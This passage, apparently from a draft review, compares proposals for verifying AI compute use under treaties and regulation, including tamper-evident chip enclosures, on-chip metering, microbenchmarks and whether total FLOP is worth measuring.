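Independent measurements would be most useful in Baker and colleagues' approach, which requires a peak rate to convert declared operations into chip-hours. They suggest estimating that rate by comparing the chip with a known one, and microbenchmarks are a practical way to do this. If Petrie and colleagues' FlexHEG design works as intended, a verifier has little need for outside speed tests but must still trust the factory that sealed the enclosure.

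The proposals differ most on whether rival states could trust a chip's built-in protections. Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that erases its secret key if anyone tries to open it, and are confident that some version of their design is feasible. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to build complex chips that two hostile governments would both trust. In the MIRI design, each side would use its own equipment to check the other's, and would never rely on keys and seals alone. Baker and colleagues expect security features inside the chip to give the most precise results eventually, but doubt that current ones could withstand an attack by a state. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

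Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell afterwards if its owner has broken into it. On-chip metering could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, Ansari proposes adapting the counters already in accelerators for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate. Regulators could also use microbenchmarks during that period to check figures from the vendor's own software.

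Researchers also disagree about whether total FLOP is worth verifying. Cankaya considers it too coarse for a treaty on AI, because it shows neither what a model can do nor how anyone uses it. The MIRI design would instead record enough to identify every pass of data through a model. The EU's legal threshold is set in total FLOP, so a regulator applying it can't avoid measuring that total. Cankaya does plan to compare a cluster's reported work with the compute, memory and bandwidth it had available. That comparison would require reliable figures for each chip, but this part of the draft is still a placeholder.
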